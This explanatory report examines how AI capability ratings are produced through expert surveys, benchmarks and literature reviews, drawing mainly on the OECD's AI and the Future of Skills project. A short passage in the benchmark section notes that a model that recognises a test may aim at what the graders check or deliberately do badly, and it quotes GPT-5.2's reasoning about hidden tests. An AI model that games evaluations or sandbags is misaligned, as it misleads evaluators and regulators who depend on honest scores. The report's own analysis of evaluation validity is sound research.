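# Rating AI capabilities by expert judgement, benchmarks and literature synthesis: validity, coverage and cost

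## What is an AI capability rating, and what are the three ways to produce one?

An AI capability rating is a statement that AI has reached a given level on a described scale for one capability, such as language, social interaction or manual work. The rating can be based on expert judgement, AI systems' scores on standard tests, or the research literature.

Suppose a ministry of education asks three people whether AI can understand a long conversation as well as an adult. The first asks a dozen specialists, most of whom think the best systems can, except when the speakers rely on hints. The second looks for a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which testers run AI systems directly), finds one made of questions about long transcripts, and reports that the top system got 91% right. The third reads the papers and finds many on picking facts out of long texts but almost none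 on understanding what speakers leave unsaid, so she answers "yes" for the facts and "nobody knows" for the rest. The example and its figures are invented. None of the three made a mistake, but their answers differ because the specialists were judging conversation in general, the benchmark score covers only one set of transcripts, and the third person could report only what had already been studied.

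### Capability, performance and rating

An AI system's capability is what it can do across a range of tasks, while its performance is its result on one of them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, explain the difference using the example of a high jumper. Being told that she has cleared 85% of her attempts is not much use, since the bars may all have been low. It is very useful to know that she clears anything up to two metres and fails above it, because we can then predict that she will fail at three metres. Most benchmark scores are success rates like the 85%. Prunty and colleagues admit that the analogy is simplistic, but it shows that a statement about capability has to link how hard a task is to whether the system will manage it.

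People outside AI research mostly want to know what a system can do, rather than how it scored on a particular test. Kearns (2026) remarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that policy makers do not care about any particular mathematics benchmark. They care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, gives a more practical reason for rating capabilities. A modern economy contains thousands of distinct work tasks, perhaps tens of thousands, but these draw on relatively few basic capabilities. Most tasks also require several capabilities, and AI may be good at some of these and bad at others.

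An AI capability rating places AI at a level on a scale. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, for example, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) had reached level 3 of 5 on its language scale by the end of 2024. The OECD means that the state of the art handles everything up to that level robustly and reliably, though a particular product may fall short.

Evaluators infer capability from performance, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in their position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, criticise them for usually leaving that inference unstated. Success on one task may not carry over to the next. Failure does not prove that the capability is absent, so *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Performance depends heavily on model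 elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings with which testers try to draw out a system's best work.

### Why one good score implies less for a machine than for a person

Exams for people can leave out the basic abilities that all candidates share. A nursing exam doesn't test whether candidates can recognise a bed or remember the previous sentence, because they all can. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers make the same assumption when they hire, because adult applicants differ in expertise but share the underlying perception, reasoning and communication. People have these abilities in common because of their evolutionary history and childhood. Machines have had neither, so a tester cannot assume that they have the same abilities. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for models that look strong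 on advanced reasoning but are unreliable at counting or simple symbol manipulation.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the error. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept could answer entirely correctly. But a keystone for people works on a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

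To test this, they had seven models define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. When asked only whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the argument about what makes an exam valid does not depend on it.

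There is a statistical version of the same worry. Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of testing, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error must average out to zero and be unrelated to the true score. This assumption is tolerable for people, who have good and bad moments. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate it, because their scores shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. If each question appears in only one wording, a longer test may not cancel out those shifts.

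Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further in their position paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They want evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares people and models on a test. Measurement invariance means that test takers with the same amount of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Without that evidence, they say, the comparison is like strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may well show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

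*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model greatly improved the results of 758 consultants on work within its abilities. Those who used the model did worse on another task that was about as hard but beyond its abilities. Researchers took the phrase "jagged frontier" from this experiment to describe the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do.

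Taken at face value, however, some evidence suggests that a good score implies more about a model's other abilities than about a person's. Models that beat their rivals on one benchmark tend to beat them on others too, and more consistently than people do across intelligence tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40–60% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

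It probably does not. The benchmarks may overlap, which is also how *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* explains its 75%. Kearns found that the dominant factor on a large public leaderboard seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Analysts also disagree on the number of factors. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that recovered eight. A correlation between models describes their order, so it supports a guess that the leader on one test will lead on the next, but not that the leader can do the next task at all. The 90% would be the same even if all 19 models failed the same household chore.

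### Who needs ratings

Education and labour planners want to know which skills schools should keep teaching and which jobs will change. To find out, they have to connect AI to occupations, and most do this through O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks each occupation involves and the abilities it requires.

Révai, Staneva and Baret, in the opening chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), describe how Frey and Osborne used it in an influential study of automation. AI researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then estimated how those labels related to nine O\*NET variables, such as originality, and used the results to predict the chances of automation for all of the roughly 700 occupations. Révai and her colleagues object that the AI researchers had only one-line task descriptions. It is also unclear whether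 the researchers allowed for abilities that O\*NET omits because every healthy person has them, such as vision and common sense. Omitting this common floor could distort a forecast for the whole labour market.

Method matters a good deal to these users. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, warns that indices of AI exposure vary widely with the method used. Older measures identified routine, lower-paid jobs as exposed, while recent ones that start from AI capabilities identify analytical, administrative and managerial work. Some of that change must reflect changes in AI itself, but the indices alone do not show how much. The OECD has since published its own exposure measure, which compares its AI capability ratings with each occupation's requirements. By this measure, routine information processing and administrative work are closest to what AI can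 do.

Regulators also need ratings, because the European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities. Safety evaluators need them to find out before release whether a system could do serious harm, so overestimates and underestimates are both dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a strong reasoning score does not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution, but also that several moderate abilities may together produce effective action in the right workflow. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) concludes that safety work has to measure capabilities, because a success rate on a test does not show what the system will do elsewhere.

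### The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project (AIFS) has used all three kinds of evidence. It grew out of a 2016 pilot in which computer scientists judged whether the technology of the day could answer each question in the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. AIFS began in 2019 with a review of existing tests and skill lists from psychology and computer science. In 2021 and 2022 it repeated the pilot and also asked experts to rate AI on school science questions and practical tasks from occupational exams. The team then turned to benchmarks because of problems with expert judgement, as Staneva explains in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. In June 2025 the OECD released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine five-level scales that draw on both benchmarks and expert judgement.

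The team wanted measures that non-experts could use as they use inflation or unemployment figures. Staneva writes that the measures should be valid, reliable and fair to different AI systems. They should also be understandable, which to her suggests having five to ten of them, with levels described in words. They should be comprehensive, covering every aspect of AI that matters for its large-scale effects, and repeatable at regular intervals. (The 2025 indicators replace "repeatable" with "responsive", which means much the same.) Finally, they should be policy relevant, which requires a comparison with human skills. Because it is hard to cover everything important in five to ten measures, Staneva proposes building each one from many components, which readers can consult separately for more detail.

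### Validity, reliability, coverage and cost

Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the capability it is meant to measure. For example, counting the objects in a picture tests simple numeracy in a person, but the hard part for a machine may be seeing the objects. A failure to see them would then wrongly lower the machine's numeracy rating.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or different raters, give the same result. In one AIFS study, the experts' numeracy ratings differed widely, partly because some pictured a single system doing all the tasks and others pictured a separate narrow system for each kind of task. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes. For example, a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm might consistently show zero, but the reading would not be valid because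 the arm has no heart.

Coverage is the share of relevant capabilities, and of the levels within each, that a method gives any information about. The Survey of Adult Skills, for example, covers reading but not lifting a patient out of bed. A method can also cover a capability but miss its upper levels if nobody has written a hard enough test.

Cost is the money, expert time and waiting that a rating takes. In 2022 AIFS tried a one-off online survey of a larger group of computer scientists, partly to see whether it had the time and money to involve more of them. This cost also recurs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends using each new model to retest any finding that AI agents cannot do something.

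### Direct and indirect measures, and the three methods

A measure is direct when somebody runs an AI system on a standard test and records the result, and indirect when somebody judges what AI can do from second-hand evidence. In Staneva's classification, benchmarks and competitions such as RoboCup, where robots play football, are direct, while expert surveys and literature reviews are indirect. The 2016 pilot was also indirect, although it used a real test, because no AI system took the test and experts instead judged how one would do.

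Staneva adds that indirect measures ultimately depend on direct ones. This is true where tests exist, but for the higher levels of the 2025 indicators, experts gave estimates even without solid performance measures, by extrapolating.

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine expert judgements. The organisers choose the experts, describe the task and the kind of AI system to imagine, and combine the experts' ratings into one, often with a discussion during the process. In July 2022, for instance, AIFS had 12 experts rate AI on 13 occupational tasks, including a nurse moving a paralysed patient and a designer creating a container lid. Experts can rate AI even on tasks that nobody has tested it on.

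With a benchmark, testers give every system the same items and score the output by the same rule. To turn the score into a rating, someone has to decide which capabilities the items draw on and what level the score represents. For example, OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The OECD uses this score to show that outsiders can learn little from such figures about which human abilities a system can replicate.

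Literature synthesis means reading a defined body of research and rating what AI has been shown to do. The reviewer decides in advance which publications and years to include, notes what each paper demonstrates and under what conditions, and compares the results with the levels of a scale. A literature map is simpler and counts papers by capability. Fang and colleagues, for example, made one by sorting 15,934 papers into 14 domains. Such a map measures research activity rather than performance, because a capability can attract thousands of papers either because AI is good at it or because AI keeps failing at it.

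## How do experts rate AI, and how far can their ratings be trusted?

Experts can rate a capability from a description alone, so they can fill gaps that benchmarks leave. Researchers build benchmarks mainly for tasks they want machines to do. Staneva mentions that they tend to neglect tasks with no obvious practical use and tasks so far beyond current technology that testing seems pointless. For both, an expert can at least estimate how far AI has to go.

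Experts can also explain why a system would fail. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* records the reasons experts gave when AIFS asked them about occupational tasks. They said robots could handle fixed objects that were easy to grasp, but struggled with flexible material such as human hair. Robots also did better in factories, where objects are kept in set places, than in homes. In a long task, errors also add up. A hypothetical robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time would complete all ten only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Reasons like these are more useful than a score alone to a ministry planning nursing courses, because they indicate what has to improve before the rating changes.

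### From many opinions to one rating

Nobody knows the whole field of AI, so organisers ask several experts and combine the answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the methods for AIFS, distinguish mathematical aggregation, where experts answer separately and the organisers average the answers, from behavioural aggregation, where experts talk until they agree.

An average can give everyone equal weight, or more weight to some. If expert i is pᵢ per cent confident that AI can do a task and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the group's rating is

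P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The same opinions can produce different ratings, depending on how they are combined. Suppose Ana and Ben each say 25% and Chloe says 100%. With equal weights, the rating is 50%, or "maybe". Suppose instead that the organisers weight the opinions by scores on a quiz, in which Ana and Ben each got two answers right and Chloe got six. The weights are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rating rises to 5 + 5 + 60 = 70%, or "probably". A majority vote gives "no", because two of the three think AI probably can't do the task.

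The classical method is based on such a quiz, made up of "seed questions" to which the organisers know the answers. The experts then answer the real questions, and the organisers weight each expert by performance on the seed questions (the scoring is more elaborate than counting right answers). This takes account of differences in expertise, but Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the test may alienate the experts. Rating AI adds another difficulty, because if the seed questions are about what AI can do, the organisers can know the answers only where somebody has already tested a system. The quiz would then favour experts who know the benchmarks, and they may not be the best judges of tasks without benchmarks.

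A one-shot survey is much simpler. Each expert fills in a questionnaire once, alone, and the organisers usually take an equally weighted average. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, collected over 4,500 ratings of work tasks from more than 150 experts in this way. They then trained a statistical model to link the ratings to the skills, knowledge and abilities that each task requires. Such a survey shows how widely opinions vary, but the experts don't exchange information, so one may rate a task without learning that a colleague knows of a system that already does it.

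The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, and they revise their own. The rounds can continue until the group agrees. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, well-known experts have less influence on the rest.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first answer the seed questions and the real questions alone. They then meet with a facilitator, usually online, mainly to discuss what the questions mean, and they don't have to agree. Afterwards they answer the real questions again alone, and the organisers combine these second answers using weights based on the seed questions. The nominal group technique also collects individual estimates before and after a discussion, but it has no seed questions and weights everyone equally.

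In facilitated groups, such as those that follow the Sheffield method, experts discuss the question from start to finish and produce the answer as a group. This suits complicated questions and experts from different disciplines, but groups can drift towards more extreme views than their members started with, become overconfident, or keep quiet about doubts for the sake of harmony. A good facilitator gets everyone to speak, keeps personal views out of the discussion and doesn't close it too soon.

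AIFS began with a facilitated group and then moved to a modified Delphi, with an online survey followed by feedback and a meeting of three or four hours. The team wanted more contact between experts than Delphi normally allows, because perhaps only one person in the group would know about a relevant system. It did not use seed questions. In some calculations it gave less weight to answers the experts were unsure about, although experts can be confident about things they don't know well.

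### The adult skills test

For the 2016 pilot, the OECD brought 11 computer scientists together for two days to rate AI on the Survey of Adult Skills. They had received the test questions beforehand, 57 on literacy and 56 on numeracy, plus a test of problem solving with computers. For each question, they answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether AI could solve it. They were to imagine a system that developers could build from existing techniques within one year for no more than USD 1 million. The OECD published the results in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*.

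Some experts had answered "Maybe" when they didn't know, and others had used it as a weak yes. For the repeat in December 2021, the team therefore asked experts how confident they were that AI could do each task, on a scale of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with "Don't know" as a separate option. Eleven experts took part, six of them from the pilot. They rated the questions online over two weeks, then met online for four hours ten days later. Each had a handout showing their own ratings next to the group's averages, and they mainly discussed the questions they had disagreed on. They could change their ratings afterwards, but none did, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

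In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions again with new instructions. The OECD added their ratings to those of the first 11 experts. It treated ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, left out the uncertain answers, and counted a question as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts thought so. By this rule, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions in 2021, up from 55% in 2016, and about two thirds of the numeracy questions. These ratings predate ChatGPT and are no guide to AI today, but they are still very useful evidence about the method because few other projects have put the same questions to experts twice.

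| | Literacy 2016 | Literacy 2021 | Numeracy 2016 | Numeracy 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the majority | 75% | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| Questions with three or more uncertain answers | about 40% | about 40% | about half | 18% |

At least two thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. When the OECD gave less weight to hesitant answers and still left out "Maybe" answers, the numeracy count fell to three.

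A majority of 62% may sound respectable, but it is hardly better than chance. About 12% of the numeracy answers were uncertain, so roughly 13 of the 15 experts had a definite opinion on a typical question. If 13 people each tossed a coin, the larger side would on average contain

1/2 + C(12, 6)/2¹³ ≈ 61%

of them, where C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose 6 things from 12. The experts were not guessing, of course. Most of them were fairly consistent from one question to the next. But the group's verdict on a question often depended on a single vote, and one different expert could have reversed it. The same calculation for literacy, with about nine definite opinions per question, gives 64%, well below the actual 78%.

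Baret and colleagues also report low values of kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For example, if two experts agree on 60% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2. If they agree on every question, kappa is 1. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers are the same, as on the easiest literacy questions, so the sizes of the majorities are probably a better guide here.

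Using only questions on which most experts agree can make AI look more capable. On the hardest literacy questions, AI's success rate was 70%, based on ten questions, when a simple majority of experts decided each rating. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, three disputed questions dropped out and the rate rose to 86%, because the experts had disagreed about tasks that AI might fail.

### Why the numeracy ratings split

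Four of the first 11 experts were very optimistic about AI's numeracy and four were very pessimistic. With the specialists included, five of the 15 gave average ratings of 20% or less and four gave 80% or more. The OECD's headline figure of two thirds therefore does not reflect what most of these experts thought.

The experts disagreed more about whether they were rating one system or several than about what AI can do. The team had asked them to rate a single system that would take the whole numeracy test. Only some experts pictured such a system, and they expected it to handle similar questions outside the test too. Others pictured a separate, narrow system for each type of question, and they gave higher ratings because narrow systems are easier to build.

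One question, for instance, shows the logbook of a saleswoman who needs her travel expenses repaid. The answer is the miles she drove multiplied by a fixed rate, plus a daily allowance. The optimists argued that developers could train a system on similar tables. The pessimists did not really dispute this, but they doubted that anyone could build a single system that would solve this question and all the others, with their graphs, maps and pictures. They therefore gave the logbook question a low rating too.

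The experts' designs differed accordingly. An optimist suggested training a separate system for each type of question and adding a classifier to send each question to the right one. This would work only for the test itself and could fail if the questions changed slightly. An expert who gave middling ratings would have combined general components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Several pessimists had in mind one model that learns from text and images together, a technique then still under development. All three designs count as a single system in some sense, so experts could follow the instruction to imagine one system and still imagine different designs.

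The same ambiguity existed in literacy but caused fewer problems. Some experts thought a system could find many answers by matching words in the question with words in the text, while others wanted it to understand the text. They also disagreed about a question with two bar charts. But most of the literacy test was text, and it resembled existing applications and familiar benchmarks, so the experts agreed more on what a system for it would look like.

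The ambiguity also made it hard to compare numeracy ratings over time. Staneva's *Overview* lists among the project's questions whether it could repeat the assessment reliably enough to track progress, and in numeracy it could not. The share of questions that experts judged AI able to answer fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, although nobody claimed that AI had got worse at numeracy. But by the majority votes of the six people who took part both times, AI's success on the second-hardest group of questions rose from 54% to 93%. Of these six, Ken Forbus raised his average numeracy rating from 51% to 98%, while Vasile Rus lowered his from 70% to 2%, explaining that he was now imagining a more general system.

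These problems were not reflected in the experts' stated confidence. In the 2021–22 assessment, 12% of the numeracy answers were uncertain, compared with 20% in literacy, where the experts agreed much more. The OECD suggests that this may partly reflect the growth of research on mathematical reasoning. By this account, experts had little evidence in 2016, so they were unsure but had similar impressions. Five years later, they had more evidence, which made them more confident but led them to different conclusions. This is plausible, but the confusion about generality seems enough to explain most of the disagreement.

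### What better instructions changed

The team tried to fix the problem by rewriting the task. In September 2022, the four specialists received a description of the skills the numeracy test measures and its question formats, along with nine example questions. Before giving their ratings, they had to describe a system that could handle the whole test. The team also replaced the USD 1 million limit, which some experts had considered unrealistic, with a budget typical of a major commercial project. It let the specialists assume changes to trivial details of format, since clicking on an answer might be hard for a machine for reasons unrelated to numeracy.

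This cleared up the scope of the task for the specialists, who said they understood what the system had to do and were no longer bothered by the variety of the questions. Their ratings still differed a lot, though less than before. Staneva measures the spread by the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, which was 35 percentage points in the first numeracy round and 24 in the second. For literacy and school science it was between 14 and 18. The improvement is hard to interpret because the team had changed the experts as well as the instructions, and a spread calculated from only four people is imprecise.

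This time the problem was that the specialists could assume developers had up to a year to prepare a system. Language models for mathematics were improving fast, and models that could read both text and images were on the way. Three of the four specialists reasoned that a project started then would succeed within the year, so they gave middling to high ratings. The fourth gave low ratings because existing techniques could not solve the test, though he agreed that AI would probably be able to within a year. The preparation period had seemed a harmless detail in 2016, but by 2022 the field was moving so quickly that it mattered more than almost anything else in the instructions, and the OECD concluded that it needed a shorter period.

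So the four had much the same view of AI but gave different numbers. The first 11 had done something similar. In discussion, they generally agreed that a specialised system could solve most of the questions if it had enough training data, and that no general system could yet do the whole test as well as a highly skilled person. An expert can say both things in a meeting but has to choose one number on a questionnaire, and readers can't tell from that number which system or date the expert had in mind.

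The experts discovered these misunderstandings only after they had given their ratings. Baret and colleagues report that experts often said in the meetings how they would change their answers, but none went back to the survey to do so. The survey had so many questions that the team felt it couldn't push busy people to rate them all twice. The published ratings therefore still reflect misunderstandings that the discussions had cleared up. AIFS also did not properly test whether Delphi produces agreement, because it had no second round of ratings, which is when opinions should converge.

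The agreement in the meetings also deserves some suspicion. It is easier to agree that AI has trouble with diverse formats than to agree on whether it can answer question 20. People may also go along with a conclusion because others seem to accept it, which anonymous ratings are supposed to prevent. Still, the experts' explanations fit their ratings well. For example, Rus's 2% makes sense given that he had a general system in mind.

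### Occupational tasks

AIFS took its occupational tasks from exams that certify workers in fields such as nursing and metalwork. Staneva argues that such exams give experts precise task descriptions and the same criteria each time. In July 2022, the 12 experts rated 13 tasks from six occupations on the same confidence scale as before. They had a week to complete the survey and met a week later for three hours. They also said which steps of each task AI could carry out on its own.

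The average ratings ran from 10% to 92%. The highest went to written questions for dental assistants, which mainly required looking up facts. Seven or more of the 12 experts agreed on nine of the 13 tasks. They thought AI could do four of these and could not do the other five. Kalamova describes this as full consensus, which overstates the agreement. If 12 people tossed coins, seven or more would land on the same side about 77% of the time, or on about ten of 13 tasks. A majority was less likely by chance among the experts, because they could also answer "Maybe" or "Don't know". Chance would also not produce averages as far apart as 10% and 92%, so the experts did agree on the tasks at those extremes, but their agreement was probably weak on some of the tasks in between.

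The experts differed less in their general optimism than they had on numeracy. Ten of the 12 had average ratings between 40% and 60%, and the other two averaged 30% and 73%. The four who specialised in robotics were somewhat more optimistic than the other eight. Kalamova warns against reading much into this, since four optimists could easily have ended up in the same group by chance.

The length of the description may have affected the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. For example, a manicure, described briefly, got 35%, while a chemical wave, described in detail, got 19%. The short description may have hidden difficulties, or a manicure may be easier and safer than putting chemicals on somebody's head. AIFS would have had to give different experts short and long descriptions of the same task to separate these explanations.

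Other descriptions left out details that the experts needed. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, with no indication of whether the part was a cup or a car. Several experts looked up the occupations online. Even the robotics specialists had trouble matching what robots could do with what a cosmetologist or metalworker does. Rating AI on a job requires knowledge of both AI and the job, and AI experts don't usually have both.

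In September, AIFS tried a different approach with nine of the tasks, expecting that experts would find it easier to rate the separate capabilities behind each task. The team took 18 capability categories from the consultancy McKinsey, such as logical reasoning and fine motor skills, each with three levels. For each task, the team selected the most relevant capabilities, and experts rated the level AI had reached and the level a human worker would need. The task's score was the share of these capabilities in which AI met or exceeded the required level.

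This calculation treats all capabilities as equally important. If a nursing task requires five capabilities and AI has four, the score is 80%, but if the missing one is dexterity, the robot may drop the patient. A better formula might have solved this, but the experts also had more basic complaints that the categories were vague and the levels confusing. In the table of categories, the examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" were object detection, light status and temperature. The experts didn't know whether to picture a humanoid robot or special equipment, or whether to rate AI's language ability in general or only as far as the task required it. When a task involved dealing with people, some raised the standard for human workers but not for machines, and many experts answered "Don't know" to questions.

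Breaking tasks into steps had worked much better. In the July study, experts said the list of steps helped them see which parts of a job AI could and could not do. This is probably because they could judge whether a robot can "place the rods in the hair" without first having to define a term like "medium dexterity". AIFS abandoned the McKinsey scales and planned to use O\*NET's scales instead, which give examples of tasks at each level.

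### Valid and reliable?

Baret and colleagues end their review by stating that AIFS has developed methods for "valid and reliable expert judgements across several domains", but a few paragraphs earlier they admit that the project "could not get adequate agreement in experts' quantitative judgements". The two statements are compatible because, on the evidence, the valid judgements are mostly verbal and the "several domains" do not include numeracy.

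The experts' ratings are best supported for literacy, where the experts agreed fairly well and their ratings rose after 2016, as language models improved. Staneva takes this as a sign that they had a solid grasp of the task. But they all knew about the new models, so a fall in the ratings would have been very surprising. The rise supports the view that AI improved, but not the figure of 80%. The statistical evidence for the rise is also not very strong. The OECD describes the increase in the experts' average ratings as significant, with a p-value of 0.08, although the usual threshold is 0.05. For the six experts who took part in both years, the p-value was 0.05. Apart from a small comparison with a real model's answers to school science questions, AIFS had little else to check the ratings against.

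Gaps in experts' knowledge also limit how far their ratings can be trusted. Staneva treats uncertain answers as a warning about validity. In every assessment except the first numeracy round of 2021, between 39% and 54% of the questions drew uncertain answers from at least a fifth of the experts. This is partly because experts specialise. Baret and colleagues point out that an expert on language may not have heard about advances in computer vision, and will then underestimate AI on a question with a picture. Combining ratings helps if the experts have different gaps in their knowledge. If most of them share a gap, an average will reproduce it, and a weighted average will help only if the weights happen to favour those who know better.

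Most of what the experts knew about AI capabilities came from benchmarks. When they rated AI on a test question, they tended to extrapolate from results on similar tests. This is sensible, but it means that their ratings are not evidence independent of the benchmarks. A rating may agree with a benchmark only because the expert had seen the benchmark's results. If the benchmark was misleading, for example because the answers were in the model's training data, the rating may be wrong for the same reason.

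Experts agreed most about literacy, for which there were many benchmarks. They agreed least about numeracy, where the problems that AI researchers studied looked rather different from those in the Survey of Adult Skills. Staneva concludes that expert ratings work better in areas where AI research is well established. But these are also the areas where expert ratings are least needed, which weakens the best argument for asking experts, that they can judge what no test covers.

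The occupational study suggests that experts can recognise a task that is far beyond AI even without a benchmark. They had little evidence about chemical waves or the nursing task, yet most of them thought that AI was not ready for either, and they gave specific reasons to do with touch, movement and safety. Tasks that AI might or might not manage are harder to rate, because the answer depends on which system, which working conditions and how much preparation the expert has in mind.

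AIFS turned to benchmarks partly because the experts kept referring to them anyway. It still used the experts to help choose and interpret the tests, and to rate AI where no tests existed.

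## What does a benchmark score say about a capability?

Benchmark testers run the AI system instead of imagining how it would perform. This avoids the confusion in the AIFS numeracy study, where the experts pictured different systems and so gave different ratings. Other testers can rerun the same items to check the result, and can test each new model on them to compare it with older ones. A computer can usually score the answers, so a benchmark can have thousands of items, far more than a panel of experts would agree to rate.

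The score itself is a narrow fact, though. Suppose a model solves 80% of the items in a benchmark of mathematical word problems. If the testers drew 500 items at random from a much larger pool, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

and the model would probably solve between 76% and 84% of the whole pool. Statistics can't take us much further than that. To conclude that the model is capable of mathematical reasoning, we also have to believe that the items represent mathematical reasoning, that the model had not already seen the answers, that the scoring was right, that the testers got the model's best work out of it, and that it would behave the same way outside a test.

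### Where the inference can fail

Each of these assumptions concerns the score's validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct validity, a term from psychology.

A benchmark's items may not represent the capability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Items can also require abilities that the benchmark isn't meant to test. A word problem tests reading as well as mathematics, so a model may fail it because it is weak at either.

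Contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Once a benchmark is popular, developers also keep the techniques that raise its score, and their models gradually become good at that particular test even if they never saw an item. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, is probably contaminated, because models did much worse on a new set of similar questions.

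Scoring errors can understate or overstate a capability. A program that accepts only exact matches may reject "one half" because the answer key has "0.5". Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average.

Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps) and the computing power the model can use while answering. GSM8K's developers, for instance, gave their model a calculator. A tester who leaves it out will get a lower score and may blame the model's reasoning. The number of attempts also matters. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers the model rarely produced, so it could do the tasks but usually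 didn't. Whether the model counts as having the capability depends on whether the user can try a hundred times and pick the best result.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. It could then work towards what the graders check and neglect what a user would need, or it could deliberately do badly, in which case the score would understate its capability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on a programming task, including the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This shows that the model's reasoning took the grading into account, but not that it would have worked differently for a real user. To find that out, testers would have to compare its work on the same tasks when they look like a test and when they look like ordinary work.

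### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the designers' conclusions.

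Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 12% took their items solely from easily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. Just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

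The benchmarks were also concentrated on a few topics. Reasoning accounted for 18.5% of them, alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) for 8.1% and code generation for 5.7%, almost a third in total. The review was about language models and excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, so it provides no information about tests of manual work.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, which was only moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.52. Bean and colleagues used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question, 0.52 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers. This is enough agreement to show that statistical tests are rare, but too little to draw much from differences of a few percentage points between the findings.

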